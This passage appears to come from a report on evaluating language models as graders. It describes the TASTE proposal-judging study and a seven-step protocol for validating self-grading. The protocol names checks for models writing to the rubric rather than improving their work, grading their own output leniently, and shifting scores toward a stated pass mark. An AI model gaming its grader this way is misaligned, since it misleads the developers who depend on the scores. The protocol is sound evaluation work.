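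Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the three models and 0.36 among the three examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 and 0.73, so the models were hardly more consistent than the examiners on the rest. Of the 26 models, 22 scored the disputed answers in or near the lenient examiners' range, and none consistently gave the strict examiner's low marks. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing a judge by its agreement with most examiners will exclude any judge that takes the minority view. The study has only 15 answers and one disputed legal point, too few to show how common such cases are, but it does show that close agreement between models can hide a real disagreement among experts.

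Research proposals are harder still to judge, since nobody knows in advance which will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

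Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of them. With 92 pairs, guessing could produce scores from about 40 to 60 percent, and the best of 19 models had a good chance of scoring near the top of that range by luck. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. Every other model, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard deviations of chance.

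Baig and colleagues also found an error that resembles template compliance. Their rubric told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models received this instruction but often judged proposals by that standard anyway. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three.

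A model can agree with experts and still be wrong. A reader of *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and the models had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal individually and four more to discuss it. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so there may be no shared expert judgment for a model to match on many pairs.

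An evaluator can still use the four-version test on such questions by giving the "wrong" versions a flaw that every expert recognises, such as a false premise or a conclusion that contradicts the reasons. The result will show whether the grader detects that flaw, but not whether it can choose the best proposal.

### A protocol for evaluators

These steps start with the checks that take the least effort, and a developer can stop early if one shows that the score is unusable. The numbers are based on the code-review template.

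1. Look at the scores the model has already given. This costs a few hours of analysis and needs no experts. If the model gives itself full marks on a criterion in nearly every review, that criterion carries no information and should go. If length and headings predict the total, template compliance becomes the leading explanation. If they don't, the score may still depend on something the predictor left out.

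2. Grade 40 stored reviews again in new prompts, using three wordings of the instructions and two runs of each. This takes 240 gradings. If the scores vary widely, a single score shouldn't decide anything, and the later steps will need more repetitions. Stable scores show only that the model is measuring something consistently. If the new scores are much lower than the original ones, the model is more lenient in its own turn.

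3. Find out which reviews were right, by running the code on new inputs or paying an expert to check it. This is usually the most expensive step, but the later steps can reuse the results. The sample should include at least 50 wrong reviews. Even then, a measured false-pass rate of 20 percent is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. If both error rates are acceptable, the developer can use the score on similar work with the same model. If the false-pass rate is high, the next steps can help to explain it. Where experts disagree, at least two should classify the reviews independently, and the disputed ones need a separate report.

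4. Run the four-version test on 40 code changes, half of them sound. This takes 480 gradings, plus the time to write the versions and have a second person check that each edit changed only what it should. A large judgment effect with a small template effect supports the judgment reading. The reverse supports the compliance reading. If both effects are small, the model gives everything about the same score, and rewording the pass mark won't help.

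5. Locate the fault by giving the grader the correct answer and having it score the same 160 texts again. If it now fails the wrong reviews, it probably couldn't find the bugs by itself, and the developer should let it run the code. If it still passes them, the criteria may not require the right content, or the grader may accept text that merely resembles it. Deleting the required evidence from reviews that earned credit can distinguish these cases. Having other models grade the same reviews costs another 160 gradings per model and shows whether the problem is specific to self-grading.

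6. If the score controls retries or training, check the outcomes of first and final drafts. This requires new outcome checks, because the model may have learned to satisfy the old ones. If the scores rise but the share of right reviews doesn't, the model is writing to the rubric. A comparison without the rubric can reveal faults that no criterion mentions. Varying the stated pass mark shows whether the grader adjusts scores to reach it.

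7. After every model upgrade, grade a stored set of anchors again. This takes between about 24 and 200 gradings, depending on how small a change the developer wants to detect. If the anchor scores have moved, the developer should repeat the four-version test before using the old pass mark.
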